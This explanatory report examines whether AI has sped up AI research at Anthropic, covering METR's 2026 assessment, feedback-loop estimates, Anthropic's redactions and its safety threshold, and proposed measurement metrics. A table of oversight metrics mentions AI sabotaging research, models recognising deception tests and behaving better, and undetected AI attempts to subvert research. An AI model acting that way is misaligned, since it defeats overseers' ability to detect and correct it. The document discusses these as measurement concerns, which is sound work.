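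The model's size could also explain the gain. Todd inferred that Mythos Preview was about five times as large as its predecessor because it cost customers about five times as much. If it also took five times as much compute to train, the figures in Cunningham and colleagues would imply a gain of about 10 points, or eight months of progress at the old pace. Such a gain would be progress that arrived earlier than it otherwise would have, and Anthropic could not repeat it every two months.

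Todd argues against the uplift explanation. In February, Anthropic's researchers reported a median twofold productivity gain from Opus 4.6. The average reported gain from Mythos Preview was fourfold. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the true gain in labour productivity was nearer 1.6-fold, and Todd agreed. Todd then estimated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute.

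If progress rises as a fixed power of labour productivity, these two figures imply a power of about 0.39. A fourfold gain in productivity would then make progress 1.7 times as fast, which agrees with Anthropic's estimate of less than 2. Doubling the pace would require researchers to be about six times as productive, and tripling it about 17 times. Even the staff's estimates were far below that. Mythos Preview also could not have helped much with its own development, so the relevant gain is from earlier models such as Opus 4.6.

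Todd had some reason to discount what staff reported. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but tasks with AI had taken them 19 per cent longer. The trial shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but it used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helped a year later.

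Thomas Kwa of METR got a higher figure than Todd by basing his estimate on output rather than opinion. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic meant coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. By Todd's arithmetic, doubling researchers' productivity would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

Todd said in advance that if Mythos Preview were really six months ahead, its 80 per cent time horizon should be around six hours. Naam, in an essay for the blog Noahpinion, reports METR's later estimate as three hours. That is half of what Todd said a six-month lead should produce, but still about three times the figure he gives for Opus 4.6. At METR's doubling time of 89 days, a tripling would take nearly five months. The estimates are too uncertain for the result to clearly favour either side.

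Todd also said he would watch whether the next one or two major models were above trend. By November, METR had added Anthropic's unreleased models to the comparison, and they were above trend. That makes a fluke or a single large training run a less convincing explanation for the whole year, although either may still account for much of the jump at Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Todd himself, in a comment quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027.

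### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while staff, compute and all other outside inputs stay constant. They derive a condition for it from the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In simplified form, the loop sustains itself if

r × e × 6.5 > 1

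Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and e is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point. The 6.5 is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms, and is the same estimate that gives 4.5 points per doubling of compute.

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The condition then requires e to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

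At 9 per cent, the loop has 60 per cent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If researchers make their algorithms 10 per cent more efficient, the better AI that results eventually adds another 6 per cent, that gain adds 3.6 per cent, and so on, to a total of about 25 per cent. Such a loop can make progress considerably faster than it would be without AI, even though the loop would fade if outside inputs stopped growing. The estimate therefore does not contradict METR's finding that AI caused most of a doubling at Anthropic.

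The threshold is very uncertain because r is. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold improvement a year across all stages of training. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 per cent, which the estimated 9 per cent would already exceed. Using an estimate of 2.5-fold for the largest models raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

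Cunningham and colleagues also describe growth spurts, in which progress speeds up because of AI and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute use tenfold, the total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold cut lowers it only to 50.5 because, as in the bottleneck formula, the unimproved process now makes up nearly all of the total. An observer who saw the burst fade might credit it to a single new method, even though AI had produced the gains throughout.

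AI might also get much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate while economic output did not. Outsiders who saw benchmark scores rise with no matching effect on the economy might attribute the scores to tuning for the benchmarks, even though research inside the AI company had sped up.

Naam thinks the loop is much weaker, and would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That is a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used here, so an initial 10 per cent improvement would grow to only 11 to 12.5 per cent. If he is right about the industry as a whole, AI could not have caused most of a doubling at Anthropic unless the loop there was far stronger than average. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

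Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's record of how its models performed on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Naam puts their 80 per cent horizon, the length of task they can complete 80 per cent of the time, at only about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. He would have expected a horizon of about four hours from GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long, based on converting ECI scores into time horizons. He grants that the two sets of tasks differ.

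This is strong evidence against the claim that AI systems were close to running AI research alone in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about how much AI helps researchers, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's chart, which Naam also cites, shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks and completing none autonomously.

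Public records of algorithmic progress give Naam some support. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on whether discoveries have sped up, examines seven data series, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. None shows a clear acceleration. METR finds this puzzling, given how often companies announce that AI has improved their algorithms. One possible explanation is that the companies are keeping the improvements to themselves.

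### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected AI to progress rapidly until it was far more capable than people in every field, and the other expected progress to slow before AI matched people at some important tasks. The participants included government officials, academics, members of civil society groups and researchers from leading AI companies. They often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

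Toner and colleagues describe four such pictures:

- AI takes over a growing share of the work, and each gain speeds up the next until people have almost no role.
- AI takes over a growing share of the work, but ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves, and progress levels off.
- AI automates some tasks completely, and the tasks it cannot do set the overall pace.
- AI automates existing tasks, but progress keeps creating new ones that only people can do.

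All four allow for a period in which AI doubles the pace of research, and they differ mainly in what happens afterward, so a confirmed doubling would not show which is correct.

People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can also explain away evidence that seems to favour the other side. At the time of the workshop, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Participants who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that performance would soon catch up. When AI automates more research tasks, those who expect fast progress will expect this to help automate the rest. Those who expect slow progress can answer that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next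 obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

Both replies are reasonable, and the argument can continue even if both sides are honest. But a theory that can fit every result is of little use for interpreting the next one. Forecasters can limit this problem by stating beforehand what would change their minds, as Todd did when he named a six-hour horizon. The result was ambiguous, but readers could see how far it was from his prediction.

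### Too little credit for AI, and too much

People have often stopped calling a task intelligent once a machine could do it, a pattern computer scientists call the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck described how critics responded to each new success by saying it was not really thinking. Chess is the usual example. Many people regarded it as a mark of high intelligence, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, they could dismiss the win as fast calculation.

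The evidence that people habitually change what they consider distinctively human as machines advance is mostly anecdotal. In *The AI Effect*, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) found that people who read about advances in AI then rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This suggests that people do make such changes, but the experiments concerned human nature, not credit for research. The changes can also be justified. Deep Blue could only play chess, so people learned that chess required less general ability than they had thought.

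People could overlook AI's contribution to AI research by treating it as ordinary software. Toner and colleagues note that some observers compare AI assistance to the move from paper to digital spreadsheets. The comparison may be fair for a tool that completes lines of code, but it becomes misleading once the tool begins to choose experiments.

AI's part in finding security flaws may often go unrecorded. Mozilla disclosed 210 flaws in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 342 in 2026 by 4 August, about 218 more than it would have disclosed by then at the 2025 rate. METR found that only 37 of the 2026 disclosures credited AI. Even if all 37 were among the extra disclosures, they would make up only 17 per cent of them. For Microsoft, 26 of 1,927 disclosures credited AI. Some finders probably used AI without saying so. But companies also spent more on finding flaws, partly because they feared attackers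 with AI, and the records do not show how much of the increase came from each cause.

People can just as easily give AI too much credit. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had actually found answers that mathematicians had already published.

METR's attempt to chart solutions to Erdős problems shows the same risk on a larger scale. The rate of solutions rose in 2026, along with a surge in solutions credited to AI, but it had also risen in 2024, for reasons METR cannot explain. METR had to date solutions by the years of the cited papers, although the list's maintainer warns against doing so. An analyst who assumed that AI had caused every recent increase would credit it with a rise that may have begun without it.

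Credit is also hard to divide when people have done much of the work before an AI system gets involved. Suppose biologists study an enzyme for several years and give their findings to a model, which then works out what the enzyme does. The model contributed only what it added to those findings, which could be a small step or the decisive one. As in the example of the two factors of 1.5, the result may have needed both the biologists' work and the model's.

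Some claims of large AI gains fail altogether. A paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that materials scientists who used AI discovered 44 per cent more materials. A commenter on the forum thread *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* noted that the university had since confidentially reviewed the paper and concluded that it should be withdrawn from public discourse.

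### What companies gain from each explanation

A company that wants to attract investors has reason to credit its progress to AI. Progress from buying more processors stops when the money runs out, but a company whose models improve its research can promise to pull further ahead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted that METR's findings came out weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever. The timing gives Anthropic a motive to welcome the findings, but it is not evidence that investors paid more because of them or that METR, which takes no payment from the companies for its work, changed its conclusions.

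Safety commitments give a company the opposite incentive. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly caused by automation. The company could stay below it by choosing a faster earlier period as its baseline, or by crediting more of the speed-up to compute and staff. In the worked example, the higher baseline alone lowers the example company's measured pace from 1.9 times the old pace to 1.6 times. Regulations that used a similar threshold would create the same incentive.

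METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. According to METR, Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. METR's criticism does not show that Anthropic meant to understate the effect of AI, and a hurried team could have made the same mistakes.

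A company may also keep the causes secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing the details of what was driving the speed-up made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders would need those details to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI, compute and new methods.

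## The 2026 outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR used Anthropic's own records to investigate whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it from speeding up further. Nobody could settle these questions from released models. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026.

### How METR worked inside the company

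The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks is roughly half a year of one person's work. Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it received. The material included benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them. Anthropic also handed over historical figures on the efficiency of its algorithms, on training compute and on headcount, along with code counts, staff surveys and records that credited particular advances to particular people. METR even saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

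Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive, and some subjects were avoided in the roughly fifteen interviews for the same reason. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring acceleration. They met with METR's team often, collected data for it, ran analyses and commented on its work. The small team could not have covered so much in eleven weeks without this help, but it also depended on Anthropic to tell it which records existed. METR was therefore better able to catch a biased reading of the data than to notice missing data.

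METR had reasons to doubt that it would find much acceleration, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening of METR's report. Research brings diminishing returns and depends on growth in compute, so the other inputs would have to grow remarkably to speed up research overall. By the end, most of the METR staff on the project thought the pace had probably doubled, although the team still disagreed internally. Their change of mind makes the finding somewhat more credible than if they had found what they expected, but readers cannot see most of the evidence that persuaded them.

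### The doubling and the range around it

In its main measurement, METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The table uses METR's figures to show how many months of progress at the old pace Anthropic would have made in one year.

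| Estimate | Pace relative to the old one | Months of old progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95 per cent interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | 24 (16 to 36) |

The 95 per cent interval accounts for chance variation in the scores under one method of analysis. The range in the next row shows how much the result varies with the choice of method, and it extends lower, to 1.1. At that value, Anthropic would have gained one extra month in the year, too little for anyone to notice. Bot Mutiny reports both the range and the 1.4 figure, but not how many of the alternative analyses gave results near the bottom of the range.

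METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, in which case its own series exaggerates the speed-up and 1.4 may be nearer the truth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's real progress. The first explanation implies a much smaller acceleration than the second, and the published figures are not enough to tell which is correct.

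METR's overall judgement of about 2 is based on both the confidential evidence and the index. It applies only to well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and standard of success. METR is less certain what the speed-up means for broader and vaguer work, such as deciding which research to pursue.

METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate general progress, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. It could be too low because METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. If Anthropic's pace was 1.5 times the old one in the first half of the year and 2.3 times in the second, the average would be 1.9, but the current pace would be considerably higher. The AECI has also sometimes risen more slowly than the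 models' real-world effects.

Those signs of a recent rise are relevant to whether Anthropic is accelerating or starting an intelligence explosion. thezvi suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. That extrapolation requires the pace to keep rising, but the 1.9 figure measures a single change of slope.

### What the unreleased models add

METR had an advantage over outsiders because it could plot models they had never seen. The Indian Express gives the codenames under which METR received them. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also lists Unreleased 2022, an older model that Anthropic never released.

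Anthropic had published a similar rate of acceleration in the spring, on much weaker evidence. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview, it calculated how the slope of its index changed with the break placed at different models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as steep. But Mythos Preview was far above the earlier line, and one exceptional model at the end of a short series can steepen the whole fitted line.

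The next release made a lasting acceleration look less likely. Claude Opus 4.7 was on the trend from before Mythos Preview, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card that a commenter quotes under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Opus models are smaller than Mythos models, so the simplest explanation was that Anthropic had trained one unusually large model while its methods improved at the usual speed. The commenter also suggested that Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 on the output of Mythos Preview, a technique called distillation. If so, Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the old trend without that training.

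The results from released models were therefore consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's system card for its small model Haiku 5.5 later reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, but this does not rule out a single jump, because a jump early in the period makes a fitted line steeper if the analyst does not allow the line to jump. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure was higher because it had included the unreleased models.

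The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small, but the later models' scores help distinguish a one-time step from a lasting increase in pace. Suppose the old pace was 15.5 points a year. A model finished half a year after Mythos Preview should then score about 8 points higher than it if progress had returned to the old pace, and about 15 points higher if progress had continued at 1.9 times that pace. With a scatter of 2 points in each score, the typical error in the difference between two models is 2.8 points, so the 7-point gap between these predictions is large enough for the result to count strongly against one of the two explanations.

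thezvi concludes that the internal models rule out the story of a single step. That is too strong. The three models ended training about six weeks apart, and with the same scatter, a slope fitted to those three alone would have an error of about 12 points a year, nearly as large as the difference between the old pace and the new one. Their evidence comes mainly from how far they stand above the earlier models. dprkay's alternative fit, with a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the old one, still has a lasting acceleration in it, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate.

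The comparison also needs the same kind of date for every model. Plotting released models at their release and unreleased ones at the end of their training would make progress look faster than it was. If Mythos Preview was finished two months before its release, a model finished six months after that release would be separated from it by eight months of progress. At the old pace, the later model would score about 10 points higher, but the plot would show that gain over six months, making the pace look a third faster.

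Together, the internal models are evidence that a lasting acceleration is more likely than a single step, but they don't show how large the acceleration is. Nobody without access to these models could have reached that conclusion in November from Anthropic's scores.

### Why METR credits most of the acceleration to AI

METR had Anthropic's own compute figures for many kinds of training, so it could check whether training compute had begun to grow faster. Outsiders must estimate this from prices or power contracts. METR is confident that the growth did not speed up. The published findings do not rule out any other cause with the same confidence. METR also had data on headcount and improvements in algorithms, but the public cannot see how far these support its conclusion. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI accounts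 for most of the acceleration now. Bot Mutiny describes the estimate of AI's current share, perhaps 80 per cent, as a guess that METR itself calls substantially uncertain. The estimate is a judgement by people who had seen the records, not the result of a calculation.

If AI's share of the speed-up grew steadily from 40 per cent in October 2025 to 80 per cent in October 2026, it averaged 60 per cent over the year. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic gained about 11 extra months of progress in that time, and AI would account for between 6 and 7 of them. Applying the 80 per cent share to the whole year would overstate AI's contribution, at about 9 months.

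Anthropic says that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, though so far AI had mainly assisted people.

The twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported came from informal Slack polls. The Indian Express reports this as an average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, while Infobae reports it as the top of the range. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

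A few huge answers can also make an average misleading. If nine people say 4 and one says 84, the average is 12, three times the gain that almost everyone reported.

It is also hard to know what staff meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised this problem about the earlier survey on Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain could mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour without burning out. But a respondent might be thinking only of the tasks she now gives to AI, some of which she would never have done by hand.

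Still, the polls conflict less with METR's estimate than they seem to. By Todd's spring figures, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity would make overall progress only about 2.6 times as fast, which is within the range METR considers plausible. METR says that surveys and interviews are consistent with AI having caused a doubling. The same responses would also fit a smaller effect if staff overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

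### What Anthropic said during the year

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with that conclusion in its May review, but not with Anthropic's argument for it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research.

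The survey in the February report had a small sample and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic also counted a missing answer to one question as a negative one. The error is small, but with so few respondents a single answer can matter. METR asked for larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and for other evidence that would give earlier warning.

Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR wrote a second review of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the report. The report still relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey answers that readers could not inspect, and METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

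In the spring, Anthropic credited the jump at Mythos Preview to its human researchers but, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out, would not give details. Anthropic's explanation is compatible with METR's later view that AI now causes most of the acceleration, since METR allows a large role for other causes in the early months. But outsiders had to take Anthropic's explanation on trust, and most of METR's in November as well.

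By August, Anthropic's position had shifted. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's new risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. Anthropic also said it was less confident of this than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that its models were scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement.

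*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about the acceleration. In public, Anthropic wrote "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

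METR's criticism is fair. The measurement is too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public version would not have guessed that Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible. The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but Anthropic left out the most useful information for readers, which was how close that estimate was to the boundary.

Another difference is that the August statement compared Anthropic's research with what it would have achieved without AI, whereas METR's main finding in November compared the company's present pace with its past pace. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI causes 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The true figure is somewhat higher if AI was already helping in the earlier period. A company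 can therefore honestly report that its pace has nearly doubled and that AI has not doubled its pace, although a careless reader will think the two claims contradict each other.

Two system cards followed before METR published. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 card, released about six weeks before METR's assessment, gives an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and the Haiku 5.5 card gives about 1.7. These cards reached people who might never open a risk report. Someone who read only the cards would have thought Anthropic was moving more slowly than METR concluded, mainly because the fastest models were still inside the company.

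### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments, Anthropic calls its threshold of doubled progress "dramatic acceleration". Based on METR's report and the policy, Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its review of the August report, METR had found it plausible that Anthropic had done so even with the models it had by mid-July.

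METR's estimate of 1.9 is just under the threshold of 2, its judgement of "about 2" is at the threshold, and both ranges extend well above and below it. The comparison is harder still because the baselines differ. METR's is the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest earlier sustained pace was 18 points a year instead of 15.5, it would need to gain 36 points a year to double it. At 1.9 times 15.5, it is gaining about 29.

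The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, which makes the threshold easier to reach. A company at 1.9 times its old pace that expects to go only slightly faster has already met the condition, whatever its last few models scored. Anthropic's internal forecasts would help show whether it expects a doubling. METR has seen some of them, but the public has not. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. That finding supports the expectation of a faster pace, but METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident of the result.

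The condition about causes is the easiest to satisfy. The policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause, and METR thinks it is the main one. Someone who put AI's share at a third rather than 80 per cent would still have to call automation a plausible cause.

Anthropic was more cautious. It wrote in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies that it had not yet done so. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the company's own analysis, including where it stands against the policy. McCandlish is the officer responsible for that policy and also helps to run the laboratory it applies to. Cotra belongs to the organisation whose findings she was interpreting. Both accept that AI has sped up the research, but they disagree about whether evidence this close to the threshold is enough to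 declare that Anthropic has crossed it.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk no matter what Anthropic removed from the report, and could say whether those conclusions depended on the missing material. uncutnews.ch describes a table in which METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told METR to remove.

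McCandlish gave two reasons for removing the details of what was driving the speed-up. They are commercially valuable, and they could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said the company was still weighing the decision.

The roadmap argument is strong for a new training method, which a rival could copy, but weaker for evidence that only shows how fast Anthropic is moving. NDTV reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Rivals could not learn how to train a model from a more precise estimate, but they might learn how much they stood to gain by automating their own research, and hurry to do it.

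Anthropic's critics focus on what the public was not shown. Brinsa argues that the public received a verdict without the evidence. METR largely agrees, writing that the report does not make the evidence transparent and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should on such an important question. If all the evidence had been published, other experts could have tried to interpret it, and some might have found a mistake. The argument would still have continued, because METR's and Anthropic's researchers both remain unsure how to fit the evidence together.

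Anthropic also removed METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. This is a serious loss, since whether progress will accelerate further depends more on those bottlenecks than on last year's scores. thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all but would have preferred fewer redactions. He urged Congress to obtain the full report and endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

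### What the records of one company leave open

The faster pace began around October 2025, but the public had no independent estimate of it until thirteen months later. In the meantime, Anthropic published a possible change of slope in the spring and acknowledged in August that AI was speeding up its research. But it withheld the scores of its newest models, the reasons for the speed-up and, in August, how close its estimate was to 2. An outsider could have known that something was happening and still have mistaken it for the effect of one large model or a moderate gain from better tools.

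The case also shows how much the attribution depends on when someone asks. An observer who accepted Anthropic's explanation in the spring would have credited human researchers, while one who read METR in November would have credited mostly AI. Both could have been right about the months they were describing. An observer who still relied on the spring explanation in October would have wrongly credited human researchers, which is the mistake that people who fear a hidden acceleration worry about, even though no one had lied to her.

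The doubling found at Anthropic is weak evidence of how often assessments at other companies would find one. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A company that expected no acceleration, or wanted to hide one, would have been less likely to invite an outside assessment.

One company's history is also not enough to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed over time. Anthropic's researchers received better models while the company was growing, gaining experience and perhaps catching up with its rivals. If METR could examine a laboratory with similar growth but much less use of AI, a slower pace there would be good evidence that automation sped up Anthropic's research. But the other leading companies also use their own models for research, so METR might have to compare teams or periods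 within a company instead.

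## Measurements that would tell AI-driven acceleration from ordinary progress

To compare teams or periods within a company, an assessor needs consistent records of who did the research, which AI tools they had and how much compute they used. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) identified large gaps in the existing data and proposed fourteen metrics to fill them. Benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and little information exists on how automation affects a company's progress or people's ability to supervise it. The experts at Toner and colleagues' workshop had also judged the existing evidence insufficient.

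### Fourteen metrics and their weaknesses

The metrics track the degree of automation, the pace of progress and the quality of oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. Several serve more than one purpose, so the table lists each under its main one.

| Tracks | What the company records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI's scores on AI research tasks | Tasks are tidier than real work and may leak into training data |
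| Automation | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Expensive, and human skill varies between trials |
| Automation | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may play it down to protect their reputations |
| Automation | How researchers spend their time | Software misses thinking away from the screen |
| Automation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Hiring also follows funding and strategy |
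| Automation | Compute devoted to each activity | Companies sort activities differently |
| Automation | Compute's share of research spending | Changes with the price of chips |
| Automation | Actions that AI may take without approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Pace | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Does not show what caused the gain |
| Pace | Staff's estimates of their own uplift | Subjective |
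| Oversight | How often monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research | Does not show how often AI would try it unprompted |
| Oversight | Tests for deception and other unwanted behaviour | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
| Oversight | Defects in AI's work, by level of human review | Some defects surface long afterwards |
| Oversight | Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Undetected attempts go uncounted |

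Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. Suppose a company spends $800 million a year on compute for research and $200 million on staff and everything else, so compute is 80 per cent of the total. If the price of compute rises by 50 per cent and the company buys the same amount, that share rises to 86 per cent, even though AI does no more of the work. The record of how the company divides its compute helps show whether automation caused the rise, because if it did, more of the compute should be going to AI agents working inside the company.

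Most of the metrics also lag, because they record automation that has already happened. The share of work automated can also be a poor guide to the pace of research. If AI does 95 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the bottleneck formula limits the speedup to 20 times. Automating the last 5 per cent would remove that limit, but a chart of the automated share would show only a rise from 95 to 100 per cent.

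Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and a company that feared government intervention might understate its automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups check the results, or that companies hire outsiders to collect the data with standard methods.

### Efficiency at fixed compute

The compute needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to measuring the pace of research itself. If methods used to become three times as efficient each year and now become nine times as efficient, the pace has doubled, because a ninefold gain used to take two years. Buying more processors does not by itself reduce the compute that a method needs.

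A precise comparison may require the company to train extra models that it will never sell. Chan and colleagues suggest cutting the cost by concentrating on the later stages of training, or by accepting rougher estimates from models it has already trained. They also warn that the metric does not measure the best attainable result. A score of 50 per cent on a benchmark could become cheaper to reach every year while the highest attainable score stays at 75 per cent.

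More compute can still distort the comparison, because some methods help more at larger scales. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM design. With a training budget of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, and with thirty times that budget it was 26 times as efficient. A company that bought thirty times the compute would see the transformer's advantage quadruple without discovering anything. To avoid crediting this to new research, an assessor has to compare the old and new methods at the same budget, and preferably at several.

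Even a perfect measurement of efficiency would not show who found the better methods. A company's human researchers might have had an unusually good year, or its AI agents might have found hundreds of small improvements.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's AI research and development by how much of it Claude does. According to Mint, the scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The AL4 share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3.

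Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, which it used its own models to rate. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

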